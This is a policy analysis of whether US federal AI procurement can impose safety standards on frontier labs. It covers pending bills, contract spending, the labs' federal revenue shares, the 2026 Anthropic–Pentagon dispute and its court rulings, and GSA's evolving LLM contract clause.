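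An installer also has less to do when an agency buys a finished product. The 2025 inventories list 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and Government Executive notes that agencies often listed Anthropic's Claude as an off-the-shelf purchase. Agencies still choose who may use such a product and for what, but the developer determines most of its behavior.

### Testing together

Several agencies may want to buy the same model. If one of them tests it thoroughly and shares the results, the others save money and can concentrate on the risks of their own use. Agencies already need to check these systems, and over time their staff would learn how to evaluate AI by doing so. Congress could draw on that expertise if it later regulated the labs directly.

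OMB gave the General Services Administration 200 days to build an online library where agencies could share contract clauses, prices and other lessons about buying AI. The results so far are poor. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) that officials at some agencies had trouble getting data scientists and other experts to judge contractors' proposals, and that the agencies did not regularly collect what they learned.

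Four agencies told Government Accountability Office (GAO) auditors that they were not prepared to share lessons through the library because their own policies didn't require them to collect any, FedScoop reported. The four were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which was supposed to build the library. The GAO thinks agencies can fix this by changing their policies, and that seems right, but the expertise that supporters hope for does not yet exist on any significant scale.

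Sharing can also spread mistakes. States often use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it without their own competition. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many governments into the same weak terms. A shared test that omits handwritten forms would likewise give every agency the same false confidence.

### Bills that would have written this into law

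Two bills in the last Congress would have written safety duties for government AI into law. The earlier one relied on the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system, and it sets no threshold that a system must meet.

The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023*, a bill in the US Congress, would have directed NIST to write standards based on its AI Risk Management Framework. Suppliers would have had to attest that they met those standards before an agency could buy their AI. The bill also called for template contract language requiring suppliers to give the government enough access to "data, models, and parameters" to test their systems properly. An agency with that access could do much more than query a system. The bill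 exempted national security systems.

Agencies would have waited up to two and a half years for binding rules under the bill. NIST had a year to issue its guidance, OMB then had 180 days, and the council that writes the common purchasing regulation had another year. Members of both parties sponsored the bill in the House and Senate, according to Mayer Brown's *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024). Neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended in January 2025.

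Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the House bill, introduced a new version with two colleagues on May 14, 2026. US Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026) would have NIST write minimum requirements for AI that agencies use or that contractors operate on their behalf. The Commerce Department could then issue them as federal standards. The new version drops the attestation and the contract language on access to models. It requires much less of suppliers directly, and a lab whose model an agency only rents could argue that it isn't operating anything on the agency's behalf. The bill went to the House science committee and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

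In June 2024, Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which focused on high-risk uses and put most of the duties on agencies. Agencies would have had to classify their AI by risk, test it before use and monitor it afterwards. Their contracts for high-risk AI would have had to cover testing, ownership of government data and the reporting of harmful outcomes. They would also have had to obtain documents from both developers and installers on the data's sources, the evaluation methods and the system's known limits. The bill would have banned a few uses, such as reading emotions from people's faces and giving citizens social scores.

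The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs agreed with the Congressional Budget Office that the PREPARED for AI Act contained no mandates on the private sector, since selling to the government is optional. That is a political advantage, and the committee counted IBM's federal business among the bill's supporters. But none of the committee's Republicans voted for the bill, which the committee approved by eight votes to three in July 2024. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on December 16, according to FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act*, about two weeks before the session ended, and died without a vote of the full Senate.

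### Where the money goes

A contractor standard can only reach firms that receive federal money, and most of that money is in defense. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 new contracts from September 2023 through March 2026, under which agencies had committed $7.2 billion. If agencies used the contracts fully, they could be worth up to $91.8 billion, with the Defense Department accounting for 98.9 percent of that total.

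These totals are rough. A keyword search misses AI purchases whose descriptions don't mention AI, and it may include large contracts in which AI is a minor part. Potential value is the most that agencies could spend under a contract, and actual spending may never come close to it. It is also unclear how much of the defense money pays for national security systems. Both OMB memos and all three bills on NIST's framework or high-risk uses either exclude these systems or treat them differently from ordinary office software.

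Large, established vendors hold most of the contract value. A 2024 study by Denford and colleagues found that Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services had entered the market. In fiscal 2025, Palantir received $27 million, or 40 percent of the Defense Department's unclassified spending through one simplified method of buying commercial technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* estimates that government contracts of all kinds brought in $2.4 billion, or 53.7 percent of Palantir's revenue, in 2025, and a company that relies on government for so much of its revenue can hardly refuse the government's terms.

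In the contract study, 87 percent of vendors have only one or two contracts, and agencies reserved about a third of the contracts for small businesses. An expensive audit requirement would apply to many of these firms, and they would probably object, as small defense contractors did to outside cybersecurity assessments.

Frontier labs appear to receive a small share directly. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. Together they come to as much as $800 million, or about 0.9 percent of the $91.8 billion. Both totals are ceilings, and the contract study may not have counted all four deals. The estimate also leaves out Google's cloud sales and any money that reaches the labs through resellers.

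That percentage greatly understates how common the labs' models are in government, because agencies often get them inside other firms' products, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which runs largely on OpenAI's models. A contract standard would therefore bind Microsoft, Palantir and the consultancies first, and would often reach the labs only through flow-down clauses, which require contractors to pass contract terms on to their suppliers.

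## How far leading labs depend on federal money

The main doubt about setting standards through purchasing concerns the labs' revenue. The argument has four steps:

1. A funding condition binds only the companies that take the money.
2. Leading labs earn nearly all their revenue elsewhere, from businesses and consumers.
3. A leading lab can therefore refuse a condition it dislikes and give up the federal money.
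4. The condition can then miss the most capable systems.

Conditions on federal money bind only the companies that take it, and even a flow-down clause needs the lab's agreement. The figures support the claim that federal contracts bring in a small share of revenue for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though less clearly for xAI. A small share does not necessarily leave a lab free to refuse the conditions, because a government can hurt a company in ways other than not buying from it. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic did refuse, but it feared losing private customers far more than losing federal contracts.

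### Where the labs' revenue comes from

The best figures are Anthropic's, because its executives gave sworn statements in court and the company later published a share prospectus. In March 2026 its head of public-sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly income a company expects to keep receiving from subscriptions and similar payments.

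Fast-growing companies usually describe their size by *run-rate revenue*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $1 billion in a month is a run rate of $12 billion. Press reports in early March put Anthropic's run rate at about $19 billion, which made the expected half billion dollars of public-sector business about 2.6 percent of the total. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* gives a run rate of $47 billion by May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the same half billion was about 1.1 percent of that. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives $81 billion from a November filing, which lowers the share to about 0.6 percent.

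The November percentage compares a March forecast with a much later total. Anthropic's government sales may have shrunk since March, as agencies stopped using its models, or grown with the rest of the company. If they had grown as fast as the whole company, they would now be about $2.1 billion a year, still only 2.6 percent of revenue.

Run rates can overstate a company's revenue, so the share is also worth checking against revenue actually received. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026) and $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Public-sector sales at a steady $500 million a year would have brought in $375 million over those nine months, or about 1.1 percent of the total.

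Most of the rest comes from companies. MediaPost reports that enterprise clients provide more than 80 percent of revenue. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average, which is several times what the whole public sector would have paid.

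The direct share may understate Anthropic's exposure to the federal government. According to the prospectus, nearly half of first-half revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three have large federal contracts and good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. Some of the revenue that passes through them may also come from federal agencies.

Figures for the other labs are less complete. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in more than $400 billion that year, mostly from advertising. The clearest federal figure for OpenAI, Google and xAI is the $200 million ceiling on each lab's 2025 Pentagon contract.

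The labs also sold to civilian agencies for almost nothing. In deals that the General Services Administration announced in August and September 2025, an agency could get ChatGPT or Claude for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, for a year or more. Even if every federal agency had signed up, none of the labs would have earned more than a few hundred dollars from these deals.

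| Lab | Total revenue | Federal or public-sector money of known size | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion run rate, November 2026 | About $0.5 billion a year (forecast from March) | 0.6% |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion in 2025 | Pentagon contract of up to $0.2 billion | 1.5% if spent in one year |
| Google | Over $400 billion in 2025 (Alphabet) | Pentagon contract of up to $0.2 billion | 0.05% if spent in one year |
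| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Pentagon contract of up to $0.2 billion | Not meaningful |

The table leaves out cloud and reseller sales, so the true shares are higher, but they would have to be many times higher to come close to Palantir's.

xAI is the exception. Its parent, SpaceX, launches astronauts for NASA and satellites for the military. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that SpaceX would take in about $15.5 billion that year, $1.1 billion of it from NASA. That is 7 percent before counting any defense work. If refusing an AI condition put the rocket contracts at risk, xAI would have much more to lose than its own federal sales. Google is in a similar position on a smaller scale, because it sells agencies many things besides AI models.

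### What a lab weighs

A lab that cares only about money would accept a federal condition when

R + B > C

where R is the federal revenue it would lose by refusing, B is the value of any indirect benefits of accepting, and C is the cost of complying, all in dollars per year. Strictly, R should be profit, because the lab also saves the cost of running the models for the government.

If B is zero, the lab accepts only conditions that cost less than its federal revenue. The federal share of its revenue is then the largest share a condition can cost before the lab gives up the federal money. That share was about 0.6 percent for Anthropic in November and would be over 50 percent for Palantir.

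An imaginary lab has $80 billion in annual revenue, $0.5 billion of it from the federal government. An agency asks the lab to test the version of its model that the government uses and to report serious incidents. This costs $20 million a year, and the lab readily accepts. Another condition requires an outside audit of every new model before anyone can use it. The resulting delays cost the lab 2 percent of its private sales, or about $1.6 billion. That exceeds its federal revenue by $1.1 billion, so the lab refuses unless the indirect benefits of federal work are worth more than the difference.

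This is awkward for supporters of purchasing standards, because the duties that would do most to reduce catastrophic risk also affect a lab's private business. A condition that covers only the models an agency buys costs a lab much less, so it is easier to impose.

However, B is clearly not zero. A lab that sells ChatGPT to a government department for a dollar may expect proper contracts later, hope that officials get used to its product, or want a say when the government writes rules. Anthropic had grounds for such hopes. Ramasamy told the court that the run rate of its public-sector business had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company had projected multiple billions of dollars within five years. A lab with that forecast would put up with more than its current federal sales suggest.

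Federal business can also affect a lab's sales to private customers. A defense contractor may prefer to use one model for all its work, and a bank may take government approval as a sign that a supplier is reliable. The government can increase B, the benefit of accepting its terms, by threatening something worse than the loss of a contract, because accepting then also means avoiding punishment.

Complying with a demand may lose a lab employees as well as require engineering work. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. A demand to drop safeguards could therefore harm such a lab even though it takes no work to carry out. The same staff might welcome a demand for more testing.

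### The Pentagon's demand

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to deploy models on the government's classified networks and that its work for the military began in June 2024. According to a later court opinion, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The dates that follow come from the same opinion.

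In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language lets the department use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier can't add its own limits. On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept the clause by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The company made an exception for fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable for that use, which could endanger soldiers and civilians. It made one for mass surveillance of Americans because it regarded such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It added that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

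In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Behind the insults is a serious argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses a tool because they, unlike a supplier's chief executive, answer to voters and courts. The opposing view is that any company may decide what it sells and on what terms, and that the department was free to buy from someone else.

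The Pentagon had suppliers other than Anthropic. OpenAI made a deal with it within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

After ending the business relationship, Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that using Claude, Anthropic's model, in the Pentagon's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". The designation also covered contractors' work for the department. Anthropic learned of the decision by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The long deadline suggests that the Pentagon relied on Claude and could not replace it quickly.

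Hegseth implied that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the designation's legal reach was narrow, because the statute on defense contracts covered only the use of Claude in work for the department. Under that reading, a maker of aircraft parts could still use Claude to serve airlines, and customers with no defense work were unaffected.

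### The losses Anthropic feared

Not all customers read the law so carefully. When Anthropic sued in March, three executives described the damage they expected, most of it outside the Pentagon.

Ramasamy expected Anthropic to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and planned Defense Department contracts. If defense contractors also cut ties, its whole public-sector business of more than half a billion dollars could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether". The finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the department. Across all customers, Rao said, the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", depending on how many customers took the broadest view of the ban.

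The direct loss of $150 million was less than 1 percent of March's $19 billion run rate. Losing even $2 billion in private sales would have been more than 10 percent. If the executives were right, the threat to private sales was at least thirteen times as large as the direct loss.

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, gave examples of how the dispute with the Pentagon had hurt the company's business. A partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in future business. The dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they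 were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic's executives made these statements in a lawsuit, and they had a reason to emphasize the worst case because showing serious harm that money could not repair later would help persuade the judge to block the designation quickly. The named deals total about $300 million, which is well short of billions, although they cover only the first few days. Much of that total was for stalled talks rather than canceled contracts.

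Figma, which makes design software, gave independent evidence of the same pressure in May, when it told investors that the dispute might hurt its sales to the government because products it sold to agencies had AI features built on Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). A company in Figma's position can protect itself by adding a second model or replacing Claude. Anthropic could then lose that company's private business as well as its federal business, even though the government never told Figma what to do for other customers.

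### Two laws and two courts

The department relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. Anthropic challenged the department's use of 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns supply-chain risks in defense contracts, before a federal district court in California. Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains both rulings. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, which have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers.

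In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order to all agencies early in the case. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on every claim except that the president had exceeded his own authority. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. She wrote that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and could give no reason to believe that it would sabotage its model. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware.

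The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk in its systems. The main dispute was over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company with openly stated terms was neither.

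The majority read the words more broadly, reasoning that to "manipulate" can mean to operate or control something with skill, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. A supplier that enforces limits on its product can do both without ill will. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". This makes some sense from a commander's point of view, since a system that stops working mid-operation is equally useless whether the cause is a spy or a licensing term.

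Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion carried out by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor is a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA likewise objects that the ruling treats open contract terms like hostile interference. If the ruling stands, the department can respond to any lab that insists on limits by threatening exclusion from its whole supply chain, not just the loss of one contract.

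The rulings rest on different statutes, so both can apply at once. Anthropic defeated the designation under the defense-contract law, but the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force. On October 13 the company asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires.

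The court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) assessed it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but they are enough to treat the September ruling as provisional.

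### Did the pressure work?

Anthropic never accepted the clause, even though a buyer as powerful as the federal government backed the demand with an unusually harsh penalty. Anthropic's run rate in November was more than four times the level in March. The $150 million a year in Defense Department revenue that it expected to lose at once is now less than it sells in a day. By this account, the revenue argument is right.

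Anthropic also had enough cash to withstand a loss of federal revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. But much of its spending is hard to cut. Fried cites an investor's estimate of $637 billion in computing commitments, many of which require minimum payments regardless of use. A lab with obligations on that scale can ignore a small loss of federal revenue, but a fall in private revenue would quickly endanger it.

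Anthropic's revenue could have grown quickly even if the dispute cost it billions of dollars in sales. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. If the dispute cost the company $3 billion in private sales over that period, revenue would have been perhaps $36 billion without it, and either figure would look like exceptional growth. Growth did slow to 45 percent in the third quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the second, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to stronger competing models and customers' complaints about some of Anthropic's own. Outsiders can't use the published figures to separate these effects from the dispute's.

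In its autumn prospectus, Anthropic still warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the dispute (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker evidence than the canceled and reduced deals in March.

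In the inequality, R was small and Anthropic was prepared to lose it. The designation raised B by making private customers nervous. Even so, R and B together were less than what the company thought it would lose by giving in, which included its principles and perhaps some of its staff. Another lab could easily have decided differently. A company with weaker growth, less cash or more customers in the defense industry would have been less able to resist the same threat.

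Only some of this pressure, though, came from the government's purchasing power. An agency that simply declines to renew a contract gives a bank little reason to reconsider its own. Private customers were afraid because officials had found Anthropic to be a security risk and Hegseth had suggested that defense contractors might have to drop the company altogether. A safety standard in an ordinary contract would carry no such threat unless officials were willing to label a lab a security risk for refusing it.

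It is uncertain whether they legally could. The 2018 act covers interference with the systems the government uses, and a lab that refuses outside testing of a model before release isn't obviously manipulating anything, even on the majority's broad reading. Judge Lin's ruling would also be an obstacle if officials punished a lab for publicly criticizing the standard. An agency would face less legal risk if it applied the same testing requirement to every bidder and rejected those that didn't meet it.

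### From leverage to safety

Anthropic refused a clause that would have removed limits on how the military may use a model, so the case shows how much pressure the government can put on a lab, but not how a lab would respond to a safety standard.

A lab might accept a demand for safety tests more readily than a demand to drop its ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic already runs safety tests, so requiring them would add less to its costs than to those of a lab that does little testing. Private customers would also react differently. If a bank's supplier refused to drop a ban on autonomous weapons, the bank would have reason to worry about the politics but not about the product. If the supplier refused a safety test, the bank might wonder what the test would have found.

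The government probably has weaker incentives to enforce a safety condition. In February the Pentagon was demanding something it wanted for its own operations. To enforce a safety condition, it would have to give up a useful model, possibly the best one available, to reduce risks that fall mostly on other people. An official might well prefer to waive the test during a conflict. The threat to stop buying is also credible only while the Pentagon has good alternatives. OpenAI's quick deal gave it one, but if all the leading labs rejected a condition, the Pentagon could enforce it only by doing without their models.

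The revenue argument's last step is that a condition can miss the most capable systems, which depends on which labs leave. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it lost its contractual hold on the lab, which went on training new models and selling them to nearly everyone else. The government still interrupted those sales in June, when export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, but its power to do so did not come from a contract.

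OpenAI, Google and xAI remained suppliers, so a safety clause in Pentagon contracts would have reached three of the four labs that won the 2025 awards, even after the fourth had gone. Purchasing standards could therefore affect a considerable share of the frontier. But those three labs stayed under terms that required them to impose fewer restrictions. If the terms had included an expensive audit of every model, each lab would have had to weigh the cost against its federal revenue, which for OpenAI and Google at least is a very small part of the total.

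## What changes at a lab that accepts the government's terms

A lab that signs a federal contract may change very little about how it builds AI, because the contract may cover only the system the agency receives and its terms may have nothing to do with safety. A contract clause for language models, published in 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), the main buyer for civilian agencies, illustrates both problems. Its first draft would have made vendors switch off some of their own safeguards. The version in force since October 19 is milder. A president worried about catastrophic risk could adapt it fairly easily, but the next president could reverse the change just as easily.

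### The system delivered and the company behind it

A lab might sell one model to the public, adapt a version of it for federal agencies, and keep a stronger model for its own researchers. The wording of a contract duty determines which of these three models the duty affects.

| Duty in the contract | Agency version | Public version | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the delivered system and report its faults | Covered | Benefits only if it has the same faults | Not covered |
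| Change how the lab trains the delivered model | Covered | Usually changes too, because both come from the same training | Not covered unless it shares that training |
| Protect the delivered model's weights from theft | Covered | Benefits if the lab protects both in the same way | Not covered |
| Run a safety program across the company | Covered | Covered | Covered |

AI clauses mostly contain duties of the first kind. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) let the government test a system "as deployed and configured for government users". An agency could use that right to discover that its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it would learn nothing about the lab's internal model, as under the Energy Department's clause.

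The October clause goes slightly further. Will reports that it requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" (large language model) to answer factual questions accurately. Labs usually train one large model at great expense and then adapt it for different customers, so a duty that changed the initial training would also change the public product. But a lab could probably satisfy this duty with cheap adjustments after that training, or by pointing to work it already does.

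The security terms are also narrow. The March draft has detailed rules to protect government data, including an agency's documents and prompts. The vendor must keep this data separate from other customers' data and largely inaccessible to its own employees. But a spy could copy the model's weights without touching any government data, and stolen weights would add more to catastrophic risk than stolen government data would.

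Contract terms can cover more than the product being bought, however. From 1965 to 2025, an executive order on equal employment required federal contractors to adopt affirmative action programs that covered much more than the staff working on federal jobs. A company that wants classified contracts must tell the government who owns and controls it. An agency could likewise ask a lab for a safety program that covers its unreleased models. The legal limits on purchasing conditions would still apply, and the lab would have to think the business was worth the burden.

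### Government-only versions

Labs already make separate products for the government. In January 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud. That June, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The company said these models refused less often when working with classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

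A lab can make a government version of its model without training a new one from scratch. It can give an existing model extra training on government documents, rewrite its standing instructions, loosen or tighten the filters that block certain requests, and run the result on separate servers. The public chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily become less careful when an agency demands fewer refusals, or safer when an agency demands better safeguards.

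Some purchasing terms keep improvements from spreading. Under the March draft, the government would have owned every "Custom Development", including model changes made specifically for it. The vendor could not "derive benefit from" these changes elsewhere without written permission. Suppose an agency's staff find a trick that makes the model reveal personal information, and the lab retrains the agency's version to resist it. On a literal reading, the lab would have needed the government's written permission to give everyone else the same fix.

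There is a good reason for restrictions of this kind. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that usage patterns can show a vendor what an agency is working on and may want to buy next. It also points out that a user who flags an invented citation may just be helping to improve the model for everyone. The October clause tries to separate the two cases by protecting records that reveal how the government works or support a conclusion about its nonpublic activities, so ordinary bug reports should be easier to reuse.

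The October text may also exempt some labs from the clause altogether. In June GSA proposed separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, whether or not they saw any government data. Nvidia objected that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model, and GSA largely agreed. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a "subcontractor" is now a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. If a cloud company runs a lab's model entirely on the cloud company's servers, the lab may never handle any of that data. This definition is sensible for a rule about protecting data, but a safety rule that used it could miss the only company able to change the model's training.

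### Evidence from other purchasing rules

Supporters of purchasing standards hope the standards will spread to products the government doesn't buy, as has happened in other fields. The best-known evidence is about buildings and comes from Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel's *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014).

Simcoe and Toffel studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private rating system for environmentally friendly construction. The policies did not apply to private developers. They matched these cities with similar ones that had no such policy and compared them over time. In the cities with a policy, private developers adopted LEED more often, and more local building professionals acquired expertise in it. Cities that adopt green policies probably also have residents who like green buildings, and matching may not fully correct for this,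 but the result held up when they used a second statistical method to address the problem.

"Government Green Procurement Spillovers" found that when California cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a green building standard, private developers in those cities used it more too. Its explanation is that developers didn't want to try LEED without experienced architects and contractors nearby, and these professionals had little reason to learn the standard until the cities asked for it. Independent AI testing could be in a similar position. If agencies regularly paid for outside tests, more testing firms would open, and banks and hospitals could hire them too. A leading lab already has its own experts, though, so this would probably help firms that install AI more than the labs that train it.

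Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) examines whether the effects of a rule for contractors outlast a company's time as a contractor. Miller used reports that employers filed with the government between 1978 and 2004 to compare workplaces that came under the affirmative action order at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under the order, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the employer stopped being a contractor and the duty ended.

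Miller argues that this is partly because the order led employers to improve how they screened applicants. Once a company has paid for a better hiring process, it has little reason to go back to the old one. An AI lab might similarly keep automated tests it built for a federal contract, because rerunning them costs little. It would be much less likely to keep a duty that costs money every time, such as a three-month wait before each release.

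The third example, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, is a closer match because it concerns software. Congress strengthened it in 1998, and since 2001 federal agencies have generally had to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The section doesn't require a company to make its other products accessible. But many vendors publish a standard form describing how well a product meets the criteria, and universities and state governments use the same forms when they buy.

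It is hard to say how much Section 508 improved products, because nearly every large technology company sells to the government, which leaves few similar companies for comparison, and other disability laws also pushed companies toward accessibility. The law also depends on federal agencies to check what they buy, and they have a poor record of following it. GSA's assessment for fiscal 2023 found that less than 30 percent of the government's most-viewed web pages, documents and other technology fully met the standard, more than two decades after the rules took effect.

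### One version or two

A company applies a federal standard to all its customers when that costs less than keeping a second version of its product. For many physical products, one design is often cheaper because a second would need another production line and a separate stock of parts. Software is different because copies cost almost nothing. Whether a lab keeps a second version of an AI model depends on the stage at which it has to make the change.

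A lab can also give up its federal business, so it has three costs to compare. The invented figures below are in millions of dollars a year, for a lab whose federal business is worth $500 million.

| Federal term | Apply it to everyone | Keep a separate version | Leave the federal market | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tests of factual accuracy | 5 | 30 | 500 | Apply it to everyone |
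| No refusals based on company policy | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | Keep a separate version |
| An expensive change to the main training run | 800 | 600 | 500 | Leave |

The accuracy tests spread to everyone because they are cheap and private customers also want accurate answers. A ban on refusals would be expensive to apply to the public, since a chatbot that answered anything would bring lawsuits and drive away business customers. The lab can instead change filters and instructions for one customer at little cost. A change to the main training run is the hardest to limit to one customer, because that would mean training a second large model. It should therefore be the most likely to spread, but it is also the term most likely to make the lab reject the deal.

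An AI lab could plausibly offer one version to everyone when a duty costs little or private customers value it. The figures could easily differ for a real lab. If the expensive training change cost only $400 million to apply to everyone, the lab would accept it and the public would benefit. Purchasing standards are most likely to spread when they require things labs were already close to doing.

### From the March draft to the October clause

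GSA first wrote its clause for the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of commercial products that federal agencies can order from. It circulated the first full draft on March 6, 2026, then made large changes, publishing a revision on June 17 and the final text in the autumn.

| | March draft | June revision | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for any AI capability | A language model will process government data, with exceptions | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data passes through it |
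| Truth and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Contractor must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Disclosure | List all AI systems used; supply documents on request | No need to reveal source code, weights or trade secrets | Supply documents and testing methods on request |
| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
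| Suspending the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removal after a serious breach | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The *Unbiased AI Principles* come from President Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI", which is also the basis for the Energy Department's clause. One principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and the other requires it to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. GSA's March draft gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma that a vendor must not favor. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that GSA dropped the example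 in June but made the duty stricter. The revision also listed ways a vendor might introduce bias, from choosing training data to writing a model's instructions.

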